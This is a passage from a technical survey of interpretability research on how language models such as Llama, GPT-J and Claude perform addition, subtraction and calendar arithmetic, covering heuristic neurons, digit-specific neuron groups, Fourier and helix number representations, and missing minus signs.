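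Nikankin and colleagues describe the method as a combination of many memorised rules, which places it between a lookup table and column addition. It is not a lookup table, because there are 90,601 possible additions with numbers from 0 to 300, and the circuit has 3,200 neurons in these layers, each of which responds to many sums. It also differs from column addition, which starts with the units, carries where necessary and moves left. A neuron for results between 240 and 270 responds to the size of the whole number, and nothing in the account requires the units to come first.

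Column addition always gives the right answer when done correctly, but Llama3-8B got 97% of additions right, along with 96% of subtractions, 92% of divisions and 84% of multiplications. If the model adds up partial evidence, it should fail when the correct answer's lead is too small. In the example, if the remainder neuron does not respond, 264 and 266 tie at 4.5, and a small bias elsewhere decides between them. Wrong answers should therefore share several patterns with the right one, for example by having the correct hundreds and tens digits but the wrong units digit.

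Nikankin and colleagues did not test that prediction, but they compared 50 correct and 50 incorrect answers. The prompts that the model answered incorrectly fitted the patterns of more neurons, so a shortage of relevant neurons did not explain the errors. The neurons' total contribution to the correct answer's logit was slightly lower for those prompts. This fits the theory, but both the difference and the sample are small.

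A bigger gap is that the account may not explain how the model computes the result. A neuron in layer 31 that responds to results between 240 and 270 needs information about the result, and the probe could already read the answer many layers earlier. Some of the late neurons may therefore be converting an existing result into logits rather than computing it. A neuron could detect a range without an existing result, since it only has to add two sizes and compare the total with a threshold. Remainders are harder to get from sizes alone, and the periodic number features in the next section are one candidate for how models compute them.

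### Neurons for single digits

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, started from an attention head. In Llama-7B, an older model than Llama3-8B, they disabled each of the 1,024 heads in turn. Disabling one head in layer 17 cut accuracy on two-digit addition from 96.8% to 42.9%. Comparative neuron analysis then looks for the neurons that connect this head to the answer. It gives each neuron a score:

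importance = log probability of the answer with the neuron's output added − log probability without it

The method calculates this score in the normal model and again with the head disabled, then ranks the neurons by how much their scores fall. For "3 + 5 =", the top neuron was in layer 28, and its activation fell from 6.21 to 0.95 when the head was disabled. The tokens it raises most are "8", "eight", "VIII" and words for eight in other languages. Another neuron, in layer 25, raises "six", "eight", "four" and "twelve", all even numbers, so it looks like one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics.

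Yu and Ananiadou describe four stages. Neurons in the early layers enrich the representations of the input numbers, and attention moves this information to the last position. There, the head in layer 17 activates neurons related to the answer. The lower of these neurons then activate higher ones. This last stage extends the bag of heuristics account, in which the neurons' contributions mostly add up. When Yu and Ananiadou disabled the lowest of the 99 most important neurons for each one-digit addition or subtraction, the activations of the important neurons fell by 15.8% on average.

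Disabling all 99 left the model unable to answer any of these sums. That is not very surprising, since the researchers chose the neurons separately for each sum by their effect on its answer. In a more informative test, they kept only the 99 and disabled all the other neurons in layers 17 to 31, and accuracy fell by 3.9%. The result was weaker for one-digit division, where keeping only the top 99 reduced accuracy by 48.7%.

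They also shrank the model by using the method on one-digit calculations to choose which 5% of the neurons in layers 17 to 31 to keep. They then briefly fine-tuned it on two-digit calculations. It reached 82.3% accuracy, compared with 89.3% for a fine-tuned model with all its neurons and 17.1% for one with a random 5%. The neurons chosen on one-digit calculations were therefore also useful for two-digit ones.

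### Separate groups for units, tens and hundreds

Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) suspected that models use different groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits of a result, even when they read and write a number like 578 as a single token. In *Modular Arithmetic*, they tested this in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and OLMo 2 7B on three-digit additions and subtractions, mostly without carries.

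To find the units group, they sorted the sums by their pair of units digits. For example, 157 + 431 and 237 + 361 are in the same class, because both involve 7 + 1. Each neuron then gets a Fisher score:

Fisher score = variation in activation between classes / variation within classes

A high score means the neuron's activation depends mainly on the units digits. Baeumel and colleagues scored neurons for the tens and hundreds digits in the same way. They then tested the groups of neurons by patching. While the model processed 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the units group's activations with those from 261 + 512 = 773. If the group controls only the units, the answer should change to 573.

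In Llama 3 8B, the answer changed exactly as predicted in 51% of additions for the units, 33% for the tens and 68.5% for the hundreds. The rates were lower in Llama 3 70B, at 24%, 15% and 33.5%. In all three models, the answer with only the target digit changed gained much more probability than any other mixture of the two results. This matters because one would expect replacing a random selection of neurons as large as these groups to disturb all three digits. Together, the groups make up 60.3% of the neurons in the relevant layers of Llama 3 8B, compared with the 1.5% that Nikankin and colleagues needed.

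Column addition also works digit by digit, but it has to pass on carries, and the groups don't seem to do that. Baeumel and colleagues took the units group's activations from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, and put them into 347 + 231. The probability of 572 rose far more than that of 582, so the units digit changed to 2 but the tens digit mostly stayed at 7 instead of rising to 8. Something else in the model must handle carries, but they did not locate it.

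They suggest that heuristic neurons may belong to these digit groups. Among the neurons with the highest scores, one that responds to even results was in the units group, and one that responds to results from 900 to 999 was in the hundreds group. They describe this as a small exploratory analysis. Not every heuristic neuron fits the idea. Nikankin and colleagues' layer 29 neuron does not belong to any one position, because whether a three-digit number is divisible by 8 depends on all its digits.

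### What tokenisation can explain

In all three accounts, as in the earlier studies, the decisive computation happens in the middle and later MLPs, at the last position. The three accounts also have in common that each neuron contributes to many sums and no single neuron determines an answer.

They disagree about what the neurons stand for, and part of the reason may be how the models split numbers into tokens. Llama-7B writes one digit at a time, so for "15 + 37 =" it first has to produce only the "5". A neuron that makes "8" more likely is useful to it, but one that covers results from 150 to 180 would be of little use. Llama3-8B has to choose among a thousand possible tokens, so it needs to determine the size and all the digits of the result in a single pass.

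Baeumel and colleagues also tested Gemma 2 9B, which splits numbers into digits. When the model was predicting the hundreds digit, the hundreds group covered 70% to 90% of the neurons per layer. The tens group was large in only a few layers, perhaps to check for a carry, and there was no units group. This is expected if the model has to produce only the next digit.

By comparison, GPT-J has single tokens for numbers up to about 520. When Yu and Ananiadou kept only the top 99 neurons in its later layers, its accuracy on two-digit subtraction fell by 37.5%. A model may need more neurons when it has to produce a whole number as a single token, but GPT-J is also worse at subtraction.

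One study found that 1.5% of the neurons are enough, while another found that 60.3% belong to digit groups. Both figures are for the same model, so tokenisation cannot explain the difference. The figures differ because Nikankin and colleagues ranked neurons by how much they change the answer, while the Fisher score ranks them by how well their activations distinguish pairs of digits. Many neurons may distinguish digits without having much effect on the answer.

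Even methods that measure effects on the answer can select different neurons. Feucht and colleagues had identified 28 neurons in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that take part in addition. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) applied a fast gradient-based method to sums from *Arithmetic in the Wild*, a dataset that also includes questions about hours, months and weekdays, and found 17 of the 28 among the method's top 40 neurons.

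### Changing the answer on purpose

Removing neurons can show that a model needs them, but if each one stands for a pattern, a researcher should also be able to produce a particular wrong answer by manipulating them. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, tried this with addition, mainly in Llama3-8B. They first patched individual neurons and selected the 320 with the largest effects. Setting these to zero cut accuracy from 92.0% to 0.3%, whereas accuracy was 92.1% when 320 random neurons were set to zero.

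Du and colleagues then ran Nikankin and colleagues' sorting test, but only for patterns that involve one digit of the result, such as "ends in 6". About 20% of the neurons passed (66 of 320). The earlier figure was 91%, but that study allowed many more patterns, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. The share of neurons with a recognisable role depends heavily on which roles the researchers include. The neurons that failed the test were not useless, as a linear classifier that used all 320 activations could identify each digit of the result with over 90% accuracy.

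The team used this classifier's weights to rank neurons for each digit. To change the model's answer to 120 + 16 from 136 to 137, they set the top 50 neurons for "ends in 6" to zero and set the top 50 for "ends in 7" to their average activations on sums that end in 7. Across all pairs of digits, such changes succeeded 81.4% of the time for the units and 68.1% for the tens, but only 39.0% for the hundreds, even with 100 neurons. The success rate for the units was also lower in other models, at 49.4% in Llama3.2-3B and 42.3% in Llama3-70B.

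Changing a final 0 to a 2 worked 95.2% of the time, but changing it to a 4 worked only 29.9% of the time. Digits four or five apart were often the hardest to exchange, while neighbouring digits were easy. Du and colleagues think this may reflect a circular arrangement of the digits inside the model. There would be no reason to expect this pattern if each digit had its own independent neurons.

The same technique corrected 213 of 388 sums in which the model had got the units digit wrong. This fits the idea that errors come from too little support for the right digit. The technique isn't a practical way to improve the model's arithmetic, though, because choosing the neurons requires already knowing the right digit.

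Little is known about how these changes affect the model's other abilities. Du and colleagues tested only arithmetic. As their closest equivalent to a control, they disabled the neurons for one digit and tested sums whose results had other digits, and performance on those sums dropped only mildly. Naganna and colleagues write that earlier work shows little damage to many non-arithmetic abilities, but neither Du and colleagues in their experiments nor Nikankin and colleagues in their ablations tested such abilities. The comparison with random neurons cannot show whether the 320 neurons are specific to addition.

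Some indirect evidence suggests that the damage would be limited. Stolfo and colleagues found that the parts of a late MLP's output that matter most for arithmetic overlap with those that matter most for recalling facts only about as much as expected by chance. But they tested this in GPT-J, and they compared rankings without removing any of those parts.

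## Addition with periodic number features

Du and colleagues suspected that Llama3-8B arranges the ten digits in a circle, because neighbouring digits were easier to exchange than distant ones. Since 2024, several studies have found such circles in language models. These findings suggest how a model might add two numbers, which the work on heuristic neurons did not explain.

### Numbers on circles

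A Fourier feature is a pair of directions in activation space that encodes a number as a position on a circle. For a number n and a period T, the two coordinates are:

x = cos(2πn / T), y = sin(2πn / T)

On a circle with period T, the number n sits at an angle of 360° × n / T. With a period of 10, each step from one number to the next is 36°, so the positions repeat after ten steps. The position depends only on the last digit, so 4, 14 and 94 share a position. A circle with a period of 2 has two positions, one for even numbers and one for odd. With a period of 100, each step is 3.6°, and every number from 0 to 99 has its own position.

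Adding two numbers means adding their angles. For 6 + 8:

| Period | Angle of 6 | Angle of 8 | Sum of the angles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 504°, which is a full turn plus 144° | A number ending in 4 |
| 100 | 21.6° | 28.8° | 50.4° | 14 |

The larger circle would be enough on its own only if the model were very precise. With a period of 100, an error of 2° can make 13 or 15 the nearest number instead of 14. With a period of 10, the same error doesn't change the nearest digit, because the positions are 36° apart. A model can use the larger circle to get a result of roughly 14 and the smaller one to determine the last digit.

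The model has the coordinates, not the angles, so it would have to add angles with the standard identities:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

On the period-10 circle, 6 is at (−0.81, −0.59) and 8 is at (0.31, −0.95). The first identity gives (−0.81 × 0.31) − (−0.59 × −0.95) = −0.81, and the second gives 0.59. The point (−0.81, 0.59) is at 144°, the position of 4. Both identities multiply a coordinate of one number by a coordinate of the other, and this multiplication is the hardest step to find inside a model.

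Finally, the model has to turn the positions into logits. Suppose each circle gives every candidate a score equal to the cosine of the angle between that candidate and the result. If all the circles count equally, some of the totals are:

| Candidate | Period 2 | Period 5 | Period 10 | Period 100 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 15 | −1 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.12 |
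| 16 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 24 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.81 | 3.81 |
| 64 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 2 |

The large circle barely separates 14 from 15, but the small ones separate them clearly. The strongest alternatives to 14 are 4 and 24, which are tied, so a model that adds this way should often be wrong by exactly 10.

### From Fourier features to a clock

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found that errors follow this pattern. When GPT-J got a sum wrong, it was off by a multiple of 10 in 93% of cases.

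Their main experiments used GPT-2 XL, which they fine-tuned on addition until it got 99.7% of sums right. They then removed either the long-period components or the short-period ones (periods of about 10 and below) from its layer outputs. Removing the long periods from the MLP outputs reduced accuracy to 35.9%, with errors of 10, 50 or 100. Removing the short periods from the attention outputs reduced it to 78.4%, with errors smaller than 6. Removing the short periods from the MLP outputs or the long periods from the attention outputs lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. So in this model, the MLPs mainly supplied the answer's rough size and attention mainly supplied its last digit.

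Zhou and colleagues traced the short periods to the vectors that the model looks up for number tokens, which it had learned from ordinary text. GPT-2 small reached only 54% accuracy when they trained it on addition from scratch, but 100% when they gave it the pretrained vectors and kept those fixed.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B without fine-tuning them, on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They proposed that these models represent a number as a combination of a line and four circles:

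helix(n) = C × [n, cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)] for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The list has nine entries, one for the line and two for each circle. They fitted the matrix C to the activations at the number's own position. A line combined with one circle makes a spiral, so they call the whole shape a generalised helix.

To test whether GPT-J uses this shape, they patched activations from a sum such as 23 + 45 into one with a different first number. Instead of the real activation, they inserted the value that the fitted helix gives for 23. If the fit leaves out something that the model needs, this should restore the original answer less well than the real activation does. At the best layer for each method, the correct answer's logit rose by the following amounts:

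| What they inserted | Rise in the correct answer's logit |
|---|---|
| The real activation | 8.34 |
| The helix | 7.21 |
| The four circles without the line | 6.83 |
| The nine directions in which the activations vary most | 6.13 |
| A polynomial in n | 3.09 |

Circles alone did better than a general-purpose summary that was free to use any nine directions. A helix that the researchers fitted to numbers in a random order had no effect, so the helix doesn't work just because it is flexible enough to fit anything. But the helix is not a complete account of how GPT-J represents numbers, because the general-purpose summary did better for multiplication by 1.5 and integer division by 5.

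Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that the model adds by turning these circles like the hands of a clock. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. These locations fit the earlier results of Stolfo and colleagues for the same model. They fit less well with how GPT-2 XL divides the computation, because in GPT-J the MLPs do most of it for all the periods.

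The researchers also found that 1% of GPT-J's neurons were enough to answer 80% of the prompts when they set all the others to their average activations. They described the input to each of these neurons as a mixture of waves in the first number, the second number and the sum. Replacing the real inputs with these descriptions preserved about 75% of performance. A heuristic neuron that responds to even results could be reading the period-2 circle, so the two accounts may partly describe the same neurons.

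Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the models represent the two numbers being added as helices and produce a helix for the sum, but they could not isolate the step that combines them. They hypothesize that the models use trigonometric identities. Small networks trained on clock-style arithmetic sometimes use a different method with the same circles, so finding the circles does not show which method a model uses. The helix for the sum also had less effect on the answer in Llama-3.1-8B than in the other two models.

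### When a circle is not enough

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by researchers who found the Fourier features in GPT-2 XL, shows that a common way of detecting such features is unreliable. The method uses a Fourier analysis, which measures how strongly a set of values repeats at each period and shows strong repetition as a spike. Spikes at periods 2, 5 and 10 appear in every system the paper examines, including simple word vectors that predate large language models. They even appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the training text, which involves no model.

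Fu and colleagues then trained two networks of about 300 million weights on the same text. One was a transformer, the design used by nearly all current language models, and the other was an LSTM, an older design. They trained probes to read a number's remainder from its vector, and scored them so that 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. For the last digit, the probes scored 85 on the transformer and about 0 on the LSTM, although the LSTM had the larger spike at a period of 10.

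This is possible because a spike depends only on averages. The average position of numbers ending in 3 may differ from that of numbers ending in 4, even when the individual numbers are so scattered that the two groups overlap. In another experiment, the researchers replaced every number in the training text with a random one, drawn according to how common each number was. The transformer still developed the spikes, but its probe scores fell to chance, which shows that it must be trained on numbers in context to learn usable remainders.

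The result undermines studies that infer modular structure from spikes alone. It matters less for Kantamneni and Tegmark, because they replaced activations and measured the effect on the answer. Fu and colleagues also found that probes could recover remainders almost perfectly from the number vectors of models with up to 671 billion weights.

In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied concepts such as the carry, the sum and the last digit of the answer in GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, always at the "=" position. They tested separately whether a concept is decodable, what shape it forms, whether the shape belongs to that concept, and whether the answer depends on it.

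When the evidence clearly favoured one shape, it was always a ribbon (a helix whose radius changes with the number) or a torus (a combination of two circles). Kumar and colleagues present this as a refinement of the helix. The alternatives they rejected included a helix with one circle but not the version with four.

It is harder to tell which concept a shape belongs to. In 23 × 17 = 391, the final 1 follows from 3 × 7 = 21, so a circle for the last digit of the answer may come from a representation of 21. The researchers removed related concepts from the activations and checked whether the evidence for the shape became stronger. It did in only 19% of 1,330 cases, each a combination of model, task, layer, concept and way of preparing the data. They classed the other 81% as inherited from related concepts. Only 46 cases passed all four tests.

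That count depends on strict thresholds and on which related concepts the researchers listed. The remaining shapes may still be useful, since changing an inherited shape affected the answer in 42% of cases, compared with 41% for a shape that belonged to its concept. Results differed more between models. Removing a shape's directions cut addition accuracy by an average of 15 points in GPT-J but only 2 in Llama.

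### A rough sum and an exact last digit

Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, found a similar split between rough size and last digit without starting from circles. In 2025, they examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. *Circuit Tracing* describes their method, which trains a more interpretable replacement for the MLPs and follows the calculation through it. The replacement's units, called features, often respond to something a person can name.

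They found two paths that run in parallel:

- On the rough path, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 leads to a feature for a sum near 92.
- On the exact path, a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leads to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

Together they favour 95, which is close to 92 and ends in 5. The rough path can be off by a few units, just as the large circle can. The exact path looks more like a memorised table than a rotation, because one feature covers only the case of 6 and 9. But that case recurs every ten numbers, so the table could be another description of a calculation on a period-10 circle. When the researchers asked Claude how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

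The feature for 6 and 9 also responds in text that isn't written as a sum. For example, it responds when Claude has to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 appeared in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence that Claude uses part of its addition machinery in ordinary text, although it comes from a few selected examples.

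None of these accounts says much about carries in long numbers. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, studied them in Qwen3-4B, which writes its answers one digit at a time from the left. It therefore has to know whether a column will receive a carry before it has written the columns to the right. They gave the model sums of three ten-digit numbers and propose that it estimates the carry as a continuous quantity:

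carry potential = (total of the next column to the right) / 10 + (total of the column after that) / 100 + …

In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens digits add up to 14 and the units digits to 11. For the hundreds digit, the carry potential is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, which rounds down to a carry of 1. The hundreds digits add up to 1 + 3 + 1 = 5, so with the carry, the answer starts with 6.

An estimate that is off by 0.05 does no harm here. But if the true value were 0.98, the same error could turn a carry of 0 into a carry of 1 and make the digit too large by one. Wen and colleagues found that the model's errors concentrate near these thresholds. In two-dimensional plots of its last layer, the activations form a cluster for each output digit, with smaller groups inside for each carry, and many errors lie between clusters. Most of this evidence comes from probes and plots. The researchers could also correct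 wrong answers using what the probes decoded. This shows that the right information was present, but not that the model uses it in the way they propose.

### Six months after August

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that a model uses one adder for different tasks. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and hours. Earlier work had shown that language models arrange the months in a circle. A model could answer by starting at August and moving halfway around the circle, or it could treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February.

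Accuracy favours the second explanation. The model always named the right month when the sum was 12 or less, such as 6 + 3 for three months after June, but it was right only 55% of the time when the sum was larger. If it were adding on a circle of months, passing December should be no harder than passing June.

To find where the calculation happens, the researchers used distributed alignment search, which learns a small set of directions in the residual stream such that patching only those directions changes one chosen quantity, such as the starting month. Just before the MLP in layer 18, at the last position, they could replace the starting month or the number of months separately, with success rates of 93% and 98% respectively. Just after that MLP, replacing the starting month mostly failed, but they could replace the resulting month 85% of the time. The pattern was similar for weekdays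 and hours. The circle of months did not appear at the last position until layers 22 to 25.

They then patched between months and plain sums in both directions:

- From "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the patch should make the model answer February. For months, weekdays and hours alike, at least 40% of such patches at layer 18 produced the predicted answer. For months, the success rate was close to the model's normal accuracy.
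- From "six months after August" into a plain sum, the patch should make the model answer 14. Over 60% of such patches produced the predicted number, including cases where the model answered 114 instead.

The second direction is especially informative because 9 and 21 both correspond to September. The model answered 9 in one case and 21 in the other, and the patches never made a month more likely. If layer 18 represented months, patches from the two kinds of prompt would have had the same effect. The extra 100 may arise because questions about months never require a hundreds digit.

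Fourier features seem to encode these numbers. Feucht and colleagues trained probes on plain sums to find circles with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The same probes found the period-2, period-5 and period-10 circles in the other three tasks, none of which has a natural period of 10. For "four months after March", where the sum is 7, they could change the model's answer from July to June by setting the positions on the circles to those for 6. But they had to make the change ten times larger than the original signal, and it failed on some prompts. The patching experiments are stronger evidence than this intervention.

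#### The 28 neurons

The researchers next looked for neurons in layer 18 whose output vectors lie largely within the directions that encode the result. They chose a cut-off by eye and were left with 28 neurons, or 0.2% of that layer's MLP. They tested them by setting either these neurons or all the others in the layer to zero. The figures are accuracies in percent, for questions that go at most once round the cycle:

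| Task | Full model | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | The 28 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of two numbers from 1 to 100 | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 |
| Months | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 |

Accuracy on plain sums falls only from 95% to 86% when these 28 neurons are the only ones left in the layer's MLP. The rest of the model stays intact in this test, including the MLPs of the other 31 layers, so the 28 neurons are not enough to add by themselves. The model still solves a quarter of the sums without them, so it also has other ways to get an answer. Most of the errors with only the 28 neurons occur when both numbers are large. The cut-off may have excluded some neurons with long periods.

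The neurons are grouped by the six periods. Each neuron's response repeats with its group's period, and its output is added to the circle with the same period. For "four hours after 18:00", the outputs of the period-10 group add up to an arrow that points to 2, the last digit of 22. The period-2 group has two neurons. When the researchers set both to zero in the months task, some of the probability moved from the correct month to its neighbours, as expected if the model can no longer distinguish odd sums from even ones.

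These neurons also offer a clue about the step that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate. Each of Llama's neurons computes two weighted sums, passes one through a function, and multiplies the result by the other. In one period-5 neuron, the first sum responds when the hour is a multiple of 5, and the second responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. The product is therefore large for six hours after 15:00, for example. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons handle the two numbers in separate weighted sums like this, which gives the kind of product that the trigonometric identities require. In plain addition, however, all the neurons mix the two numbers in both weighted sums, so the clue is weakest for the task that the clock account was meant to explain.

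Kumar and colleagues found that shapes had little effect on addition in the same model. This may be partly because they intervened after layers 16 and 24 but not after layer 18. They also removed the shape of one concept at a time, whereas Feucht and colleagues patched everything they had found that encoded the result.

The account fits weekdays less well. If Monday counts as 1, the sums that appear after patching are too high by 4, as they would be if Monday counted as 5. Changing the positions on the circles worked best with a third numbering, in which Saturday is 0. Feucht and colleagues have no good explanation for this, though the ablations leave little doubt that the 28 neurons matter for weekdays too.

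#### The right sum and the wrong month

Llama-3.1-8B can add correctly and still give the wrong month. For example, it gets the wrong answer when asked which month is twenty months after October. The answer is June, because 10 + 20 = 30, which is two full years plus 6. When Feucht and colleagues patched from months questions that the model had answered incorrectly into plain sums, 63% of the patches revealed the correct sum. The success rate for months questions in general was about the same, so the adder seems to work nearly as well when the final answer is wrong.

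So the model must often fail later, when it converts the sum into a month. Two other results support this. First, accuracy falls with each 12 the model has to subtract, from 100% for sums up to 12, to 68% for sums from 13 to 24 and 31% for sums from 25 to 36. Second, when the researchers patched large sums from plain addition prompts into months questions, the model made much the same mistakes as usual.

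A model with a working addition mechanism can therefore still fail a task that needs only one addition and one conversion, and school word problems require more steps than that. Ablating the 28 neurons makes the model worse at month problems, so a search based on accuracy would correctly identify them as important. But improving them would probably do little for "twenty months after October", because the sum is often already correct. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse how the model turns 14 into February, so the components behind most of these errors remain unidentified.

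## Subtraction compared with addition

Most experiments so far used addition, where the order of the numbers doesn't matter and the answers were never negative. In subtraction, 45 − 23 and 23 − 45 have different answers, and for the second the model has to write a minus sign before any digits.

The sign is hard to write first because it can depend on the last digits of the problem. The hundreds digits determine the sign of 325 − 129, but in 325 − 329 the hundreds and tens digits match, so the sign depends on the units. The sign also affects the digits that follow. The units digit of the answer to 325 − 329 is 9 − 5 = 4, whereas subtracting in the written order gives 5 − 9, or 6 after borrowing. In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) studied small networks that they had trained only to add and subtract. They conclude that these networks compute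 both differences for each pair of digits and select one once the sign has been determined.

A model that represents 325 as a single token has no separate digits to compare, but it must still determine which number is larger before it starts its answer.

### The missing minus sign

In *Can LLMs subtract numbers?*, Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025) tested eight base models, which are trained to predict text but not further trained to follow instructions. They generated addition and subtraction problems in the same way, using numbers that each model reads as single tokens. These ranged from 0 to 999 for Llama-3 and OLMo-2, but only from 0 to 9 for Gemma-2 and Qwen3. The first number was larger in half the problems and smaller in the other half. Each problem appeared in five wordings, all asking for the answer in a box.

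Qwen3-8B got almost 100% of the additions right but only about 57% of the subtractions, and OLMo-2-32B got over 99% and about 56%. Some models, including Llama-3-8B, did poorly on both. Most of the gap came from problems with negative answers. Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-27B and Llama-3-70B were nearly perfect when the first number was larger, and got less than 5% right when it was smaller. Rewriting problems like 3 − 7 as −7 + 3 did not change the pattern, so the order of the numbers is not the cause. The pattern also held for numbers that the models split into several tokens, which matters because the main test gave Gemma-2 and Qwen3 only single digits.

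These are the percentages of correct answers on problems with negative results:

| Model | No examples | No examples, ignoring the sign | Five examples | Five examples, ignoring the sign | Instruction-tuned version, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.3 | 24.9 | 0.0 | 95.6 | 100.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 2.7 | 33.8 | 0.0 | 92.0 | 100.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 8.1 | 33.5 | 31.5 | 87.7 | 91.4 |
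| Llama-3-70B | 0.2 | 49.1 | 1.5 | 90.7 | 99.9 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 3.7 | 95.6 | 19.0 | 99.1 | 99.5 |
| OLMo-2-32B | 13.7 | 96.6 | 5.1 | 94.5 | 88.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.4 | 36.9 | 4.9 | 96.4 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 64.4 | 72.4 | 55.1 | 90.7 | 100.0 |

Jobanputra and colleagues describe the typical error as the right number without its minus sign, such as 4 for 3 − 7. When the prompt has no solved examples, this description fits only the two OLMo-2 models well. Five of the other models were right less than half the time even when the sign is ignored. The prompt format may be part of the reason, since Llama-3-8B also struggled with addition on these prompts but gets nearly all of Nikankin and colleagues' bare sums right.

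Five solved examples fixed most of the errors in size but helped much less with the sign. With them, Gemma-2-9B gave the right size 96% of the time but never the right signed answer. Qwen3-14B, the only model that had usually written the sign, got worse with more examples and was right only 15% of the time with ten.

The wording may also have encouraged models to leave out the minus sign. At least three of the five versions ask for the "difference", and in everyday English the difference between 3 and 7 is 4. But the wording can't be the whole explanation, because a model that always answered the other two versions correctly would have scored about 40%, and most scored below 10%.

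### Encoding the sign and writing it

Jobanputra and colleagues trained linear probes on the final-layer activations of Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B to predict whether the result should be negative. The probes were over 99% accurate for all three models. The researchers conclude that the models represent the sign internally but often fail to write it.

The experiment establishes that the information needed for the sign reaches the last layer and often has no visible effect on the answer. It doesn't quite show that the model works out the sign. Whether a − b is negative depends on a weighted sum of the two numbers, with weights of 1 and −1, and a linear probe computes weighted sums. If the activations contain 3 along one direction and 7 along another, the probe can subtract them itself, even if the model never did. Getting the size of the answer right doesn't prove that the model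 worked out the sign either, because a model that treats 3 − 7 and 7 − 3 as the same problem would also answer 4.

One could test whether the models use this information by moving the activations along the probe's direction and seeing whether a minus sign appears. Jobanputra and colleagues did not try this, but *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar, 2026) describes a similar test in five instruction-tuned models with 14 to 72 billion weights.

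Each of the five models was first asked for the signed answers to 48 plain subtractions, such as 476 − 675. The sign was right in 237 of the 240 answers. In four of the models, the preference for the sign they wrote, as measured by the logit lens, peaked at the very end of the network, often in the final layer. In Gemma-3-27B, about half of the peaks came at layer 5 instead.

The interventions used longer problems involving determinants and integration by parts, where the models wrote a wrong minus about twice as often as a wrong plus. Many of these signs join two terms in a derivation rather than mark a negative result, so the error isn't simply the reverse of the missing-sign error. Agarwal and colleagues looked for a direction in the late layers that favours the minus sign and subtracted it. In Llama-3.3-70B, this changed 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in a fresh set of integration problems.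 But it also changed 95% of the model's correct minus signs in the determinant problems, so the direction evidently represents minus signs in general rather than wrong ones. In Phi-4, the subtraction changed only about 4% of wrong minus signs, although the sign seemed just as clearly localised there. Researchers may therefore be unable to correct a sign even when they know where in the model it is determined.

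Instruction tuning, by contrast, almost removed the missing-sign error. The tuned versions of the eight base models got between 88% and 100% of the negative results right. Jobanputra and colleagues suspect that the training data explains the improvement, because OLMo-2's tuning data includes subtractions with negative results. Quirke and colleagues' small networks were also worse at negative answers until the researchers made such problems more common in training.

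The comparison between base and tuned models is not entirely fair, because the tuned models could write up to 500 tokens and the base models only 20. This gave the tuned models room to work through the problem before answering. Still, most of the base models could already produce the right magnitude when given a few examples, so tuning may have changed how the models turn a result into an answer more than how they calculate it. If so, comparing only the accuracy of the two versions would greatly overestimate how much their arithmetic differs.

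### One arithmetic circuit or several?

In Llama3-8B, addition and subtraction share the attention heads that collect the numbers and the operator. They share less of the later processing, though the measured overlap depends on the method used.

The evidence on subtraction comes almost entirely from problems with positive results. Nikankin and colleagues left out negative results because they take more than one token, and Baeumel and colleagues tested digit groups on subtractions that had positive results and needed no borrowing. On such problems, subtraction can be easier or harder than addition. GPT-NeoX-20B, the model in Baeumel and colleagues' layer-by-layer study, got 95% of its larger subtractions right and 79% of its larger additions. Pythia-6.9B got 4% of Nikankin and colleagues' subtractions right and 30% of their additions.

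Nikankin and colleagues looked for the smallest set of heads that kept faithfulness high for each operation in Llama3-8B. Addition, subtraction and division each needed six heads, while multiplication needed 20. In the table, L2H2 means head 2 in layer 2.

| Heads | Operations that use them |
|---|---|
| L2H2, L15H13, L16H21 | All four |
| L14H12 | Addition, subtraction, multiplication |
| L13H21, L13H22 | Subtraction, multiplication |
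| L5H31 | Addition, division |
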